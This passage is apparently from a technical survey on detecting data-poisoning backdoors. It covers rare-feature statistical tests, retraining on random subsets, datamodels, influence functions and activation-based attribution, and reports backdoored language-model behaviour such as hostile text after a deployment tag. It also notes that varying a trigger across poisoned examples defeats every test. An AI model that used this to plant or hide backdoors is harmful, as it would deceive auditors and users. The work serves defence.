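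An attacker who knows the method can also use a fainter trigger, but must then poison more of the data. When Lin and colleagues tested this with 10% of the data poisoned, RPP caught 99.7% of the poisoned examples in balanced data but only 46.5% when the large class was 200 times the size of the others.

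## Why triggers that occur once or a few times are missed

When only a few examples carry a trigger, even a perfect association may not be significant after correction for multiple testing. The strongest possible result for a feature with *r* carriers is that all of them show the outcome. If the feature has no effect, this happens with probability *p*0ʳ, where *p*0 is the background rate of the outcome, so an exact one-sided test can't give a smaller p-value. For a feature with one carrier, the smallest possible p-value is *p*0.

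The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used all contained the same keyword, so the number of examples with that keyword is far above any such limit. But if the attacker varies the trigger across poisoned examples, each version is a separate feature that appears in only one or a few of them.

### The smallest possible p-value

To pass a cut-off *c*, a feature needs at least log *c* / log *p*0 carriers. The table gives this number, rounded up, for the 50,000 words of the review example and for a billion distinct phrases. Both cut-offs keep the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%.

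| Background rate *p*0 | Carriers needed with 50,000 words (cut-off 10⁻⁶) | Carriers needed with a billion phrases (cut-off 5 × 10⁻¹¹) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 4 |

The number of carriers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. In the table, testing 20,000 times as many features at most doubles the number of carriers needed. For the same reason, the auditor gains little by testing fewer words. The correction can leave out words that have too few carriers to pass, because a word's carrier count doesn't depend on the labels. If only 10,000 of the 50,000 words have 18 or more carriers, the cut-off for those words rises to 5 × 10⁻⁶, and 18 carriers are enough instead of 20.

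These numbers are the minimum for detection, and they are enough only if there are no exceptions among the carriers. At a background rate of 0.001, two carriers out of two would pass the cut-off for 50,000 words, but two out of three would not, because the probability of getting a result at least that strong by chance is 3 × 10⁻⁶.

The bottom rows also assume that the outcome stays rare after the attack. If an attacker adds 250 answers with a system command to a set of 20,000, the measured background rate is at least 1.25%, and a trigger needs four carriers instead of two to pass. A trigger that occurs once can't pass even if its carrier is the only example with the outcome. Fisher's exact test then gives a p-value of 1/20,000 (5 × 10⁻⁵), which is 50 times the cut-off. The trigger would pass only if the auditor tested at most 1,000 features.

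When two carriers are enough to flag a word, duplicates become a serious source of false alarms. Suppose an honest answer containing a system command appears twice in the data. Any word that occurs only in those two copies then has two carriers, both with the outcome. The calculation treats the copies as independent evidence, so the auditor has to remove duplicates and near-duplicates before testing.

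### SKAT and C-alpha on singletons

Pooling rare features in SKAT doesn't help if each has only one carrier. Suppose a group contains *m* features with one carrier each, no two features share a carrier, and all the weights equal *w*. A feature's score is 1 − *p*0 if its carrier has the outcome and −*p*0 if not. If *m*₁ of the carriers have the outcome, the sum of squares is

*Q* = *w*²[*m*₁(1 − *p*0)² + (*m* − *m*₁)*p*0²] = *w*²[*mp*0² + *m*₁(1 − 2*p*0)]

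At a background rate of one half, the last term vanishes and *Q* is the same for every set of labels. In the earlier example of 20 tokens with five carriers each, four of every five carriers were positive. If the attacker gives each of those 100 reviews its own spelling of the trigger, the burden *z* is still 6, but *Q* is 25. The usual chi-squared approximation then gives a p-value of 0.48, and would even if all 100 reviews were positive.

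At any other background rate, *Q* depends on the labels only through *m*₁, the number of carriers with the outcome. A burden test uses the same count, but SKAT detects an excess in only one direction. If 70% of all reviews are positive, 1 − 2*p*₀ is −0.4, so *Q* falls as more of the carriers are positive. Twenty unique words that appear only in positive reviews give a *Q* of 1.8, against a null average of 4.2, and a p-value of about 0.99.

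The C-alpha test has the same weakness. Neale, Rivas and colleagues designed it for genes with both harmful and protective variants, so it tests the variance of the effects instead of their mean (*Testing for an Unusual Distribution of Rare Variants*, 2011). *A Flexible Approach for the Analysis of Rare Variants* explains that the estimated effects of neutral variants scatter around zero by chance, and that real effects widen the scatter.

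For a yes-or-no outcome, C-alpha takes each feature's squared score, subtracts the value expected by chance, *rp*0(1 − *p*0), and adds up the differences, where *r* is the number of carriers and *p*0 is the background rate. For a singleton whose carrier has outcome *y*, the difference simplifies to (1 − 2*p*0)(*y* − *p*0), which is zero for either label in balanced data (*p*0 = ½). With two carriers, the difference in balanced data is +½ if their labels agree and −½ if they don't, so a feature needs at least two carriers to give a variance test any information in such data.

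*A Flexible Approach* generalises the test to start from a normally distributed estimate of each variant's effect, such as a log odds ratio. A singleton has no usable estimate because its odds ratio is zero or infinite. The auditor could merge all the singletons into one feature, but that would be a burden test.

### When no test can work

*Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Sparse Binary Regression* (Mukherjee, Pillai and Lin, 2015) proves that in some of these situations every possible test fails, however strong the effects are. In its simplest case, every example has exactly one of *p* features, each feature has *r* carriers, and an unknown set of *k* features affects the outcome.

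The theorem assumes that the outcome is balanced, so examples with a harmless feature have the outcome with probability one half. It also assumes that the link between effects and probabilities is symmetric, as in a logistic regression without an intercept, so an effect of a given size can move the probability equally far up or down. Finally, it assumes that the signs of the effects are unknown. A feature that matters therefore shifts the probability by at least some amount Δ in either direction.

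The test only has to decide whether any feature has an effect, not which one, so if that is impossible, finding the trigger is too. Mukherjee and colleagues call a test powerless if its false-positive rate and its worst-case probability of missing the effects add up to at least 1 as *p* grows. Such a test does no better than flagging data sets at random.

When each feature has only one carrier, no test can detect triggers better than chance, whatever the number of triggers or the value of Δ. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether each trigger forces its carrier's label to be positive or negative. Each label is still positive with probability one half and independent of the others, so the poisoned data have the same distribution as clean data. The same argument applies to reviews with several unique words, because a sum of effects with random signs is as likely to be positive as negative.

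A test can still detect particular sets of singletons. If 20 unique words form a group of their own and all have positive labels, the burden *z* is 4.5. But averaged over all possible combinations of signs, any test flags poisoned data exactly as often as clean data, so it can gain power against some combinations only by losing power against others.

An auditor who knows the direction of the effects can do better, because the total number of positive labels then carries information. Chance gives this total a standard deviation of √*p*/2, and *k* triggers raise it by *k*Δ, so detection requires *k*Δ to be well above √*p*. (With *k* written as *p*¹⁻ᵅ, the published theorem requires Δ² to be far larger than *p*¹⁻²ᵅ. This seems to be a misprint for the reciprocal, since Δ can't exceed one half.)

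With 10,000 singletons, 250 triggers that all have positive labels raise the total by 125, or 2.5 standard deviations. Twenty triggers raise it by 0.2 standard deviations. If *k* is much smaller than √*p*, no test can detect the triggers better than chance, even if the auditor knows which label the triggers are associated with. The auditor also needs an independent estimate of the background rate. If every review contains a unique word, the total is the number of positive reviews in the data set, and the auditor can tell whether that number is unusual only by comparing it with trusted data.

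When each feature has two or more carriers, a large number of triggers can be detected even if their signs are unknown, because the labels of each trigger's carriers agree. Suppose 10,000 words have two carriers each. If all the words are harmless, about 5,000 pairs of labels agree by chance, with a standard deviation of 50. If 500 of the words are instead triggers whose carriers always agree, there are 250 extra agreements, a shift of 5 standard deviations. Mukherjee and colleagues show that the sum of squared *z*-scores is the best test here, apart from a constant factor. This sum is SKAT with each score divided by its standard deviation.

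If *k* is much smaller than √*p*, a second carrier is not enough. Every test is powerless when *r* is far below log *p*, because perfect triggers are hidden among harmless features that look perfect by chance. With 10,000 words of four carriers each, about 1,250 harmless words have four identical labels. Seven perfect triggers add only about six to that number, well below its standard deviation of 33. Each extra carrier halves the number of coincidences, so *r* has to grow in proportion to log *p*, as in the table of minimum p-values. The natural logarithm is about 11 for 50,000 words and 21 for a billion phrases, but these are not exact requirements for a particular data set, because the theorem only describes what happens as *p* grows.

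Mukherjee and colleagues saw this pattern in simulations with 10,000 features. With four carriers per feature, no test they tried could detect the effects when only two or seven features had one. When 159 or 631 features had one, the sum of squares detected the effects, but a test based on the largest *z*-score did not.

When *r* is far above log *p*, weaker effects also become detectable. For one trigger among 50,000 words, 250 carriers are enough in theory to detect a rise in the share of positive labels from 50% to about 65%.

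Mukherjee and colleagues extend the results to tables in which a few examples have more than one rare feature. The Dallas Heart Study data fit this description, since about half of the 93 variants appeared in only one person and few people carried more than one rare variant. A table of all the words in a set of reviews has far more overlap, so the theorem applies better to a table of only the rare words.

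### Rare and continuous outcomes

The proof for singletons depends on positive and negative effects cancelling out, which they can't do when the outcome is rare. If 0.1% of answers contain a system command, a feature that raises the log odds of a command by 5 increases its probability to 13%, and one that lowers them by 5 reduces it to nearly zero. The average of these probabilities is about 6.5%, or 65 times the background rate. In balanced data, the same effects give probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%, which average 50%.

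This can make a small number of triggers visible. Among 10,000 answers that each contain a unique word, about ten would contain a system command by chance. If 20 of the unique words are triggers and their answers all contain commands, the total rises to about 30. The probability of getting 30 or more by chance is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, whereas the same 20 triggers in balanced data shift the total by only 0.2 standard deviations. However, an auditor who already suspects system commands doesn't need the test, because it would be easier to read the roughly 30 answers that contain one.

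A continuous outcome can also restore power. A trigger can at most make a yes-or-no label certain, but it can shift a numerical outcome by any amount. If the noise in that outcome is normally distributed, one carrier is enough when the trigger shifts its value by about √(2 log *p*) standard deviations, where *p* is the number of features. For 50,000 features, this is 4.7 standard deviations. An example's loss might work as the outcome, but typing errors also produce extreme losses, so a singleton with a high loss is weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

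### Merging the rarest features

An auditor who assumes that rare triggers all act in the same direction can recover the information that SKAT loses by merging them into one feature. *SAIGE-GENE+ improves the efficiency and accuracy of set-based rare variant association tests* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that automates this for genetics. It merges all the variants in a gene that occur at most ten times in the sample and tests the merged variant together with the more common ones. In the example of 100 reviews with unique spellings, the merged feature has 100 carriers, 80 of them positive, and a *z* of 6.

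The main purpose of merging was to reduce false positives. Zhou and colleagues analysed genetic data from 160,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large health database. For very rare variants, SKAT and SKAT-O gave too many small p-values when people without a disease outnumbered those with it by more than 30 to one. For an outcome that appears in 1% of answers, the ratio is 99 to one. Merging largely removed the problem in tests of four diseases with ratios from 1:32 to 1:267. It also strengthened the evidence for some known associations. For example, the p-value for *BRCA2* and breast cancer fell from 0.0017 to 7.6 × 10⁻⁸.

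Merging does not reduce dilution. If five of a group's 500 unique words are triggers, they raise the merged count by 2.5 on average, but the count's standard deviation is 11.

The auditor also has to decide how rare a word must be to enter the group. Zhou and colleagues tried three frequency limits for each gene and corrected for the extra tests. Of 92 associations with yes-or-no traits, the stricter limits revealed 17 that the loosest limit alone had missed, but they missed nine others because of the correction.

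### Combining p-values with ACAT

The aggregated Cauchy association test (ACAT) is a group test that combines the p-values of individual features. *ACAT* (2019) introduced it because other group tests can lose much of their power when only a few features have an effect. The test transforms each p-value *p*ᵢ into tan((0.5 − *p*ᵢ)π), averages the results to get *T*, and converts *T* into a combined p-value of ½ − arctan(*T*)/π.

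A very small p-value becomes about 1/(π*p*ᵢ), which is large enough to dominate the average. So if one word in a group of 20 has a tiny p-value and the rest are unremarkable, the combined p-value is about 20 times the tiny one. *Cauchy Combination Test* (Liu and Xie, 2019) proved that correlation between the p-values hardly changes the tail of the null distribution, so the auditor doesn't have to model how the words overlap.

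The table compares three group tests on balanced data. The cut-off for 2,500 groups is 2 × 10⁻⁵, and ACAT combines one-sided p-values.

| Group | Burden test | SKAT | ACAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 singletons, 80 of them positive | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.48 | undefined |
| 20 tokens with four positives out of five | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0085 | 0.19 |
| One token with 20 positives out of 20, and 19 harmless tokens with 20 carriers each | 0.3 | 0.007 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

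Only ACAT detects the single strong trigger in the last row, and it barely does. It fails in the middle row because it takes an average, which can't exceed its largest term. The combined p-value is therefore never below the smallest one in the group, even when many tokens carry weak evidence.

In the first row, a positive singleton has a one-sided p-value of 0.5 and a negative one has a p-value of 1, which the formula turns into minus infinity. Zhou and colleagues note that the Cauchy combination doesn't work if any p-value is 1, so in that case they use the smallest p-value with a Bonferroni correction. For these singletons, that would still give 1.

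Geneticists therefore use a version called ACAT-V, which merges variants with fewer than ten copies into a burden test and combines that test's p-value with those of the more common variants. Wang, Abbruzzese and colleagues (2026) found in *Application of the STAAR framework in detecting rare variant associations* that ACAT-V has its own problems with yes-or-no outcomes. They used STAAR, which combines burden tests, SKAT and ACAT-V, to compare 1,784 cognitively healthy elderly people with 11,508 others.

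One gene had a p-value of 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, but the signal came mainly from a single variant with one carrier, who was in the healthy group. About 13% of the participants were in that group, so the exact p-value for one carrier is about 0.13 before any adjustment for covariates. The reported value almost certainly came from a failed approximation. An auditor can make the same check on any feature that seems associated with a rare outcome by multiplying the null model's probabilities of that outcome for the feature's carriers. A reported p-value smaller than this product is wrong.

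In another gene, every variant had fewer than ten copies, so ACAT-V gave the same p-value as the burden test and the program counted the same evidence twice. Wang and colleagues changed the program to leave out ACAT-V in such genes, and when the merged variants have fewer than ten copies in total. After these and other changes, five of the nine signals from protein-coding variants in this comparison disappeared, including the strongest, which originally had a p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

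Requiring at least ten copies of a trigger compensates for inaccurate approximations in the test, and has little to do with how much information the data contain. When two labels are equally common, the lowest p-value that ten examples containing the trigger can give is about 0.001. When the target label has a background rate of 1%, an exact test can reach 10⁻⁶ with three examples containing the trigger.

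### Higher criticism

Higher criticism also uses single-feature results, but it tests whether the data set as a whole has more moderately strong associations than expected by chance. For a given threshold, it counts the features whose *z*-scores exceed the threshold in absolute value, subtracts the number expected by chance and divides by the standard deviation of the count. It repeats this for several thresholds and takes the largest result. Mukherjee and colleagues' version for yes-or-no outcomes uses exact binomial probabilities and flags the data set if the result exceeds about log *p*.

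Suppose that each of 50,000 words has 20 carriers, and that 150 of the words are triggers with 17 carriers on the same label. The two-sided p-value for each trigger is 0.0026, far too large to meet the cut-off of 10⁻⁶. But chance alone would produce only about 129 words with labels this unbalanced, and the data contain about 278. The excess is 13 standard deviations, which is above log 50,000, or 10.8. The auditor learns that something is wrong and gets a list of suspect words, nearly half of them harmless.

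Mukherjee and colleagues proved that when *r* is far above log *p* and *k* is much smaller than √*p*, higher criticism succeeds almost whenever any test can. But it doesn't help with triggers that occur only once. In balanced data, every word that occurs once has a *z* of 1 or −1, so no threshold separates triggers from harmless words.

When the outcome is rare, using a normal approximation causes false positives because it underestimates how many harmless words will seem associated with the outcome by chance. With 20 carriers per word and a background rate of 1%, about 50 of 50,000 harmless words would have three or more carriers with the outcome. The normal approximation predicts practically none, so higher criticism would flag almost any clean data set.

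A more basic problem is that ordinary words like "excellent" are related to the label even in clean data. The null hypothesis is that no word is related to the label, so higher criticism would correctly reject it for any real set of reviews, and the auditor would learn nothing about poisoning. As with single-word tests, trusted data could help by supplying a background rate for each word.

### Exact p-values from resampling

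Resampling can correct the false positives that rare outcomes cause. Only the carriers affect a group's scores, so the auditor can use the null model's probabilities to simulate outcomes for them alone instead of shuffling the whole data set. Liu and colleagues point out that resampling is usually too slow for the very small p-values that large studies need. But with 20 carriers, there are only about a million possible combinations of yes-or-no outcomes, so a computer can list them all and calculate an exact p-value.

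*Exome-wide association study of treatment-resistant depression suggests novel treatment targets* used an efficient resampling method from the SKAT software to calibrate p-values for variants with few copies. *Efficient and accurate mixed model association tool for single-cell eQTL analysis* used a saddlepoint approximation for larger samples.

The correction can be large. Suppose a group contains 20 singletons, the outcome's background rate is 1%, and two of the carriers have the outcome. The normal approximation gives the burden test a p-value of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, close to the cut-off for 2,500 groups, but the exact p-value is 0.017.

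Exact p-values are correct only if the null model's probabilities are right and the examples are independent, so duplicates or differences between sources that the model omits can still make them wrong. If those assumptions hold, the false-positive rate never exceeds the chosen level, and is often far below it because so few different p-values are possible. In balanced data, a word that appears in 19 examples can never pass a cut-off of 10⁻⁶, so the test has both a false-positive rate and a power of zero for that word.

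A trigger that occurs once has only one label, and no recalculation can provide more evidence. To get more, an auditor needs a different method, such as retraining models on random subsets of the data.

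## Retraining on random subsets to measure each example's effect

A developer can train models with and without a rare example as many times as the compute budget allows. The results form a table with a row for each trained model and a column for each training example.

### How many runs the test needs

Suppose an auditor trains *M* models, each on a random half of the data. Any given example is in about *M*/2 of the training sets and missing from the rest. Let *d* be the amount by which including the example changes the average outcome, and *s* the standard deviation of the outcome across runs. The average of *M*/2 outcomes has variance 2*s*²/*M*, so the difference between the two averages has variance 4*s*²/*M* and standard deviation 2*s*/√*M*. Dividing *d* by this gives the expected *z*-score:

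*z* = *d*√*M* / (2*s*)

The number of carriers, *r*, doesn't appear in the formula. Power depends on the number of runs and on the size of the effect relative to the noise. An expected *z* of 5 takes 400 runs if *d* is half of *s*, 10,000 if *d* is a tenth of *s*, and 250,000 if *d* is 2% of *s*. With 20,000 examples to test, the Bonferroni cut-off is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, or a *z* of 4.56, so an example with an expected *z* of 5 would pass about two times in three.

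The noise comes from random seeds, from scoring each model on a limited number of prompts, and from the other examples, since each run includes a different set of them. Suppose *k* poisoned examples each add *d* to the outcome and nothing else varies. The random inclusion of each one contributes a variance of *d*²/4, so *s* is *d*√*k*/2 and *z* is √(*M*/*k*). A *z* of 5 then requires 25 runs for a single poisoned example, 500 for 20 and 6,250 for 250. In the single-feature test, by contrast, more carriers make the trigger easier to find. The calculation also assumes that a few poisoned examples still produce a measurable behaviour, which for most backdoors they won't.

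A regression on all the inclusion columns at once can remove the noise from the other examples. Ordinary least squares needs more runs than examples, but sparse regression can work with fewer.

### Datamodels and feature strength

A datamodel is a regression of this kind, with a weight for each training example. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) fitted a separate datamodel for every image in the training set, so each image served as both training data and a test input. The poisoned images already contain the trigger, so the auditor doesn't need to know what it is.

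They predicted the margin, which is the model's score for the image's given label minus its highest score for any other label. A poisoned image has a high margin if the model has learned the backdoor from the other poisoned images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the weights form a table of 2.5 billion entries. Each entry estimates how much including one image in the training set raises the margin on another.

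The strength of a feature is how much the average margin on examples that contain it increases when one more such example enters the training set. Khaddaj and colleagues give rare dog breeds as an example of a strong feature, because each extra picture of a breed helps the model recognise it. Sky and grass are weak features. They also added a red square to 1% of CIFAR-10 images and relabelled them. As more of the altered images entered the training set, the margin on images with the square rose steadily, while the margin on clean images stayed the same.

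We can estimate the strength of any feature from the table of weights by taking the average weight that images with the feature have on one another and subtracting the average weight that images without it have on images with it. Finding the poison therefore means finding a set of images that strongly support one another's labels.

This works only if the trigger is the strongest feature in the data set among those carried by the same number of examples. Khaddaj and colleagues assume this because they consider a trigger otherwise indistinguishable from a natural feature. They argue that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no basis for a defence to single out the weaker one. They add that a successful attack raises the margin from low with no poison to high with all of it, so the strength must be large somewhere in between. However, the assumption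 has to hold at the number of poisoned images in the random subsets, and the argument doesn't guarantee that.

### Searching for the block of poisoned images

If the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough gap and the datamodels are accurate enough, the poisoned images are the unique set of *p* images whose rows and columns form the block of the table with the largest sum, after a correction for images that raise every margin. Suppose each of 500 poisoned images adds 0.05 to the margin on every other poisoned image, and all other weights are zero. The poisoned block sums to about 12,500, while a random choice of 500 images would contain about five poisoned ones and sum to about 1.

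An exact solution is impractical. The problem is NP-hard, and a commercial solver took several days on a simplified version. The auditor doesn't know *p* either. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* therefore uses an approximate search:

1. Pick a candidate size *k* and a random set of *k* images.
2. Find the swap of one image inside the set for one outside it that most increases the block's sum, and repeat until no swap helps.
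3. Do this from 1,000 random starting sets for each candidate size.
4. Score each image by how often it ends up in a final set, counting each appearance as 1/*k*.
5. Remove the highest-scoring images and retrain.

The team tested this on eight attacks, training 100,000 small image classifiers (ResNet-9) for each. They removed the highest-scoring 10% of images, or 20% for the second attack in the table. The AUROC column gives the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so 50% is chance. The other columns give the percentage of test images containing the trigger that the retrained model classified correctly. ISPL is another defence, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help a model classify clean ones.

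| Attack and poison rate | AUROC of the search | No defence | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Datamodel search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed labels, 1.5% | 94.3 | 19.9 | 31.0 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Changed labels, 5% | 92.3 | 12.9 | 13.6 | 85.8 | 83.1 |
| Changed labels, 1.5%, second version | 74.4 | 49.6 | 78.2 | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| Changed labels, 5%, second version | 80.2 | 10.7 | 13.3 | 85.2 | 83.7 |
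| Unchanged labels, 1.5% | 93.4 | 75.6 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 83.7 |
| Unchanged labels, 5% | 93.2 | 41.9 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Unchanged labels, simpler attack, 5% | 91.1 | 71.7 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 84.0 |
| Unchanged labels, simpler attack, 10% | 95.5 | 52.1 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

The datamodel search was the only one of the three defences to neutralise all eight attacks. But ISPL did slightly better on the first six, and the datamodel search clearly beat it only on the last. The search also lowered accuracy on clean images by between 1.6 and 3.3 percentage points, because often most of the images it removed were clean. At a poison rate of 1.5%, 750 images are poisoned, but the search removed the top 10%, or 5,000 images, so at least 85% of those removed were clean.

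### When there is too much poison

Before running the search, Khaddaj and colleagues checked the strongest-feature assumption using their knowledge of which images were poisoned. They scored each image by how much the poisoned set as a whole supported that image's label, then measured how well the score separated poisoned from clean images. The AUROC was at least 97% for seven attacks but only 60.9% for the first attack with 5% poison.

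The cause was redundancy among the poisoned images. That attack used 2,500 of them, so each random half contained about 1,250, give or take 25. The model learned the backdoor equally well from any number in that range, so adding or removing one poisoned image made no difference. When the team instead trained on random 30% subsets, each with about 750 poisoned images, the AUROC rose to 99.3%. For the other changed-label attack with 5% poison, random halves gave an AUROC of 97.7%, so an auditor can't predict the problem from the amount of poison alone.

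To see how much the inclusion rate matters, suppose a data set contains 20 poisoned examples, and the backdoor appears whenever a training subset includes at least three. Including a given poisoned example then changes whether the backdoor appears only if the subset contains exactly two of the other 19. If each example enters a subset with probability *q*, the formula for *z* becomes *d*√(*Mq*(1 − *q*))/*s*.

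| Inclusion rate | Share of runs with the backdoor | Effect of one poisoned example (*d*) | Runs needed for *z* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.98% | 0.0003 | 190,000 |
| 30% | 96% | 0.04 | 3,200 |
| 10% | 32% | 0.29 | 750 |
| 2% | 0.7% | 0.05 | 3,800 |

Nearly every model has the backdoor when each is trained on a random 50% of the data, but almost none do at 2%. The best sampling rate depends on how many poisoned examples there are and how many it takes to implant the backdoor, and the auditor doesn't know either number.

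### Average marginal effects

One solution is to vary the inclusion rate from run to run. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2022) used rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% to estimate each example's average marginal effect, which is the average change in the outcome when the example is added to a random subset, with each inclusion rate counting equally. If the rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, this is the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each player contributes to a team.

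They estimate all the effects together with the LASSO, a regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. In a run with inclusion rate *q*, an example's entry in the table is proportional to 1/*q* if the run included it and to −1/(1 − *q*) if not. These entries average zero at every rate, and each coefficient is proportional to the example's average marginal effect. If only *k* of *N* examples have an effect, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to *k* log *N*, so a larger data set requires few extra runs. The LASSO was much more precise than simply comparing averages. In one experiment on book reviews, 98% of the examples it selected were poisoned, against 6% for the comparison of averages when set to find the same share of the poisoned examples.

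Lin and colleagues use knockoffs to control false positives. They give every example a second, fake column, drawn at random with the same inclusion rates but never used to choose the training data, so it can only be associated with the outcome by chance. They set any negative coefficients to zero, subtract the fake column's coefficient from the real one's, and select the examples where the difference exceeds a threshold. The number of examples where the fake coefficient exceeds the real one by more than the threshold estimates the number of false positives. If there are two such examples and 40 selected ones, the estimated false discovery rate is 5%. In most experiments the team set the target rate to zero, so the threshold had to be high enough that no fake coefficient exceeded its real one by more than that amount.

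The table shows the average results when the auditor starts from a triggered test input that the model misclassifies. Precision is the percentage of selected items that were poisoned, and recall is the percentage of poisoned items that the method selected. "Fine-tuned" means the team fine-tuned the fully trained model on each subset instead of training a new one from scratch. The approximate numbers of runs follow from the team's formula.

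| Data | Poisoned | Runs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 50 of 50,000 images | 12,500 | 96.9 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 50 of 50,000 images | 18,700 | 97.5 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 20 of 49,970 images | 2,500 | 95.3 | 58.8 |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 20 of 49,970 images | 15,000 | 99.0 | 64.8 |
| Handwritten digits, from scratch | 10 of 3,578 writers | 1,900 | 100 | 78.9 |
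| ImageNet, fine-tuned | 5 of 5,025 web sources | 740 | 100 | 78.0 |
| Amazon book reviews, fine-tuned | 11 of 1,000 groups of users | 2,600 | 99.0 | 97.3 |

A fixed inclusion rate of 50% did far worse. Recall was 3.2% for the 50 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and 7.8% for the digits, although all the selected examples were poisoned.

The method missed nearly half the poisoned images in some experiments. Deleting only the selected images in the first row would leave about 23 poisoned ones, and 20 were enough for the same attack to work in the third row. But an auditor who looks at 27 poisoned images will probably notice the red square they share, and can then search for it directly.

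Fine-tuning cut the time for each CIFAR-10 run from 108.5 seconds to 7.9, making it about 14 times faster. At those speeds, the first row represents about 16 days of computing and the second about 41 hours. Fine-tuning removes a backdoor the model has already learned only when the subset contains little or no poison, so the team used sampling rates from 50% down to 1%. Fine-tuning was also noisier. With 20 poisoned images, it found less than 1% of the poison, while the same number of runs from scratch gave a recall of 58.8%.

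Lin and colleagues also compared their regression method with SCAn, the detector that splits each class's representations into two groups. The regression did as well or better, most clearly with 20 poisoned images, where SCAn failed. In another test, three attacks with different triggers each poisoned 20 images. SCAn put nearly all the poisoned images into one group together with many clean ones, whereas the regression selected the images from whichever attack the test input came from, with a precision of at least 96%. The comparison isn't quite even, since SCAn starts with a set of clean data and the regression starts with a test input known to have triggered the backdoor. SCAn's precision fell less when the methods were set to find most of the poisoned images.

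An auditor can reduce the number of training runs by sampling groups before individuals. In one experiment, researchers divided about 300,000 Amazon reviewers into 300 groups by time and poisoned a few users in two of the groups. Each run included or excluded whole groups, then individual users within the included groups. With 1,500 runs, the method found 60% of the poisoned users at almost 100% precision, while the version without groups had not yet found any.

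### Influence functions

Training even 740 copies of a large language model is out of reach for most auditors, so much recent work estimates the effect of an example from a single trained model. The classic approach is the influence function. It asks how the model's parameters would change if one training example counted slightly more, and what that would do to some measure of behaviour, *φ*:

influence = −∇*φ*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*

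Here ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss on the training example, the direction that most increases that loss. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and multiplying ∇*L* by −*H*⁻¹ gives the resulting shift in the best parameters. The gradient ∇*φ* converts that shift into a change in behaviour. The derivation assumes the loss has a single minimum, which isn't true of neural networks, and for large models *H* is also approximated.

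Redundancy is a bigger problem for influence functions than for random subsets, because an influence function estimates the effect of small changes to the full training set, where every other poisoned example is present. When Lin and colleagues removed random parts of a poisoned CIFAR-10 set, the model's confidence in the attacker's label for a triggered image stayed the same until they had removed about half the data. Any one example therefore had almost no effect on the full model.

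*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness of influence functions, their tendency to pick training examples that share surface details with the test prompt. For a question about revenge whose answer mentioned identity checks and speech laws, the top-ranked themes included legal terms and tax relief. Concept Influence replaces *φ* with the activity of a direction inside the model that represents a concept, such as "evil". It ranked harmful fine-tuning data better than ordinary influence functions while using about the same compute. A much simpler score, based only on how strongly each example activates the direction, was 20 times faster and often nearly as good, but it sometimes failed when the harmful data looked unlike the test prompts.

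Half of the examples in those fine-tuning sets were harmful, so the results provide little evidence about rare triggers. A preference for surface matches might even help with a trigger, since the poisoned examples and the triggered prompt share it. In the paper's one experiment with a trigger, Kowal and colleagues trained a toy model with 33 million parameters to produce hostile text after a deployment tag. They compared the model's internal features before and after that training and used the new ones to rank the training data. The area under the precision–recall curve was 0.946, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The method needed no prior knowledge of the trigger, but it did need the model from before the poisoned training.

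### Tracing a trigger that nobody planted

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied a trigger that arose by accident in OLMo 2, an open language model with publicly released training data. The model's last training stage used 378,341 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter version complied with 7.6% of harmful requests that came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It almost never complied with the same requests without the instruction.

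They took the model from before this stage and subtracted its average internal activations on refusals from its average on harmful answers, which gave a direction representing the behaviour. They computed a direction for each training pair by subtracting the activations on the rejected answer from those on the preferred one, then ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched that of the behaviour. Many of the top pairs were labelling mistakes, in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

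To check the ranking, they removed the top pairs and retrained the model. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after retraining. The model trained on the original data gave 7.6%. LESS is a gradient-based approximation of influence, and the judge is a language model that rated each answer's toxicity.

| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | Cost of ranking |
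|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | none |
| LESS | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | $320 |
| Language-model judge | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | $500 |
| Activation directions | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | $30 |

All three methods found pairs that contributed to the behaviour, and the activation method did best only when it removed 30,000 pairs, or 8% of the data. Reversing the preference in those pairs, rather than removing them, lowered the rate to 1.7%. But reversing 30,000 random pairs also lowered it, to 5.0%, so part of the improvement did not depend on the ranking. The reported margins of error, about half a percentage point or less, cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. The spread in the random row suggests that training runs vary by more than that.

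Pooling also worked here. Twenty language models had written the answers, and some had written far more than their share of the top-ranked answers. Removing all the pairs from the four models most over-represented at the top cut the rate to 2.3%, or to 1.2% with a variant of the ranking.

The judge came close without access to the model's internals, which is consistent with a broader comparison. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested attribution methods on tasks such as finding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among about 10,000 harmless ones. Simple classifiers sometimes matched or beat the attribution methods. These methods also did much worse when the harmless data included refusals of toxic requests, which look like unsafe examples but teach the opposite behaviour.

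### Why a ranking is not a test

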